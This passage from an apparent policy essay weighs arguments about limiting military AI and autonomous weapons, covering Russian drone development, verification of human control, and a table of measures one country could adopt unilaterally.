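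That is a good argument for exempting missile defence, but a poor one against limits on choosing targets for an air campaign. The building in Minab was a fixed target, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that waiting a day to check it would have harmed the United States. Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS, rejects the idea that ethical worries slow the American military down. He blames its bureaucracy, its purchasing process and a culture that resists change. He favours faster adoption and wants rules because commanders need weapons that work as intended. The Patriot shootdowns support him, since the Army lost the use of the system because trust in it had been lost.

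Rivals may also refuse to follow the rules. CSIS and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* both cite the V2U, a Russian drone, as evidence that Russia is not holding back. CSIS is inconsistent about how far Russia has progressed. It describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, but also writes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. CSIS recommends that the United States experiment now in its own exercises, which is compatible with strict limits on what the weapons may do in a real crisis.

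Verification is the hardest objection to answer. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but as Black, Eken and colleagues noted, a software update could change how much control people keep over a weapon. A government that agreed to keep people in control could break its word overnight, and its rival might never find out. How much this matters depends on what happens to a country that keeps a limit alone:

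| Measure | If only one side adopts it |
|---|---|
| Limits on area and time | Its own weapons make fewer mistakes, but some targets escape |
| Pause before counter-attacks | It can stop an automatic exchange, but gives a deliberate attacker time |
| Odds and sources in AI reports | Its leaders decide on better information, at the cost of some staff time |
| Training for those who approve targets | Its officers catch more errors |
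| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | It loses little if its forces can survive a first strike |
| Approval for every shot, including missile defence | More of the enemy's missiles get through |
| Incident hotline | It achieves nothing unless the other side answers |

Most of these measures help the country that adopts them, so it can act without a treaty and without knowing what its rival's software does. Cheating is a serious problem mainly for limits on weapons that have to react within seconds, where a government would be unwise to rely on a promise it cannot check. Similarly, a country that fears losing its nuclear forces in a first strike may be more willing to keep people in the decision if its missiles and submarines are better protected than if its rival signs another statement.
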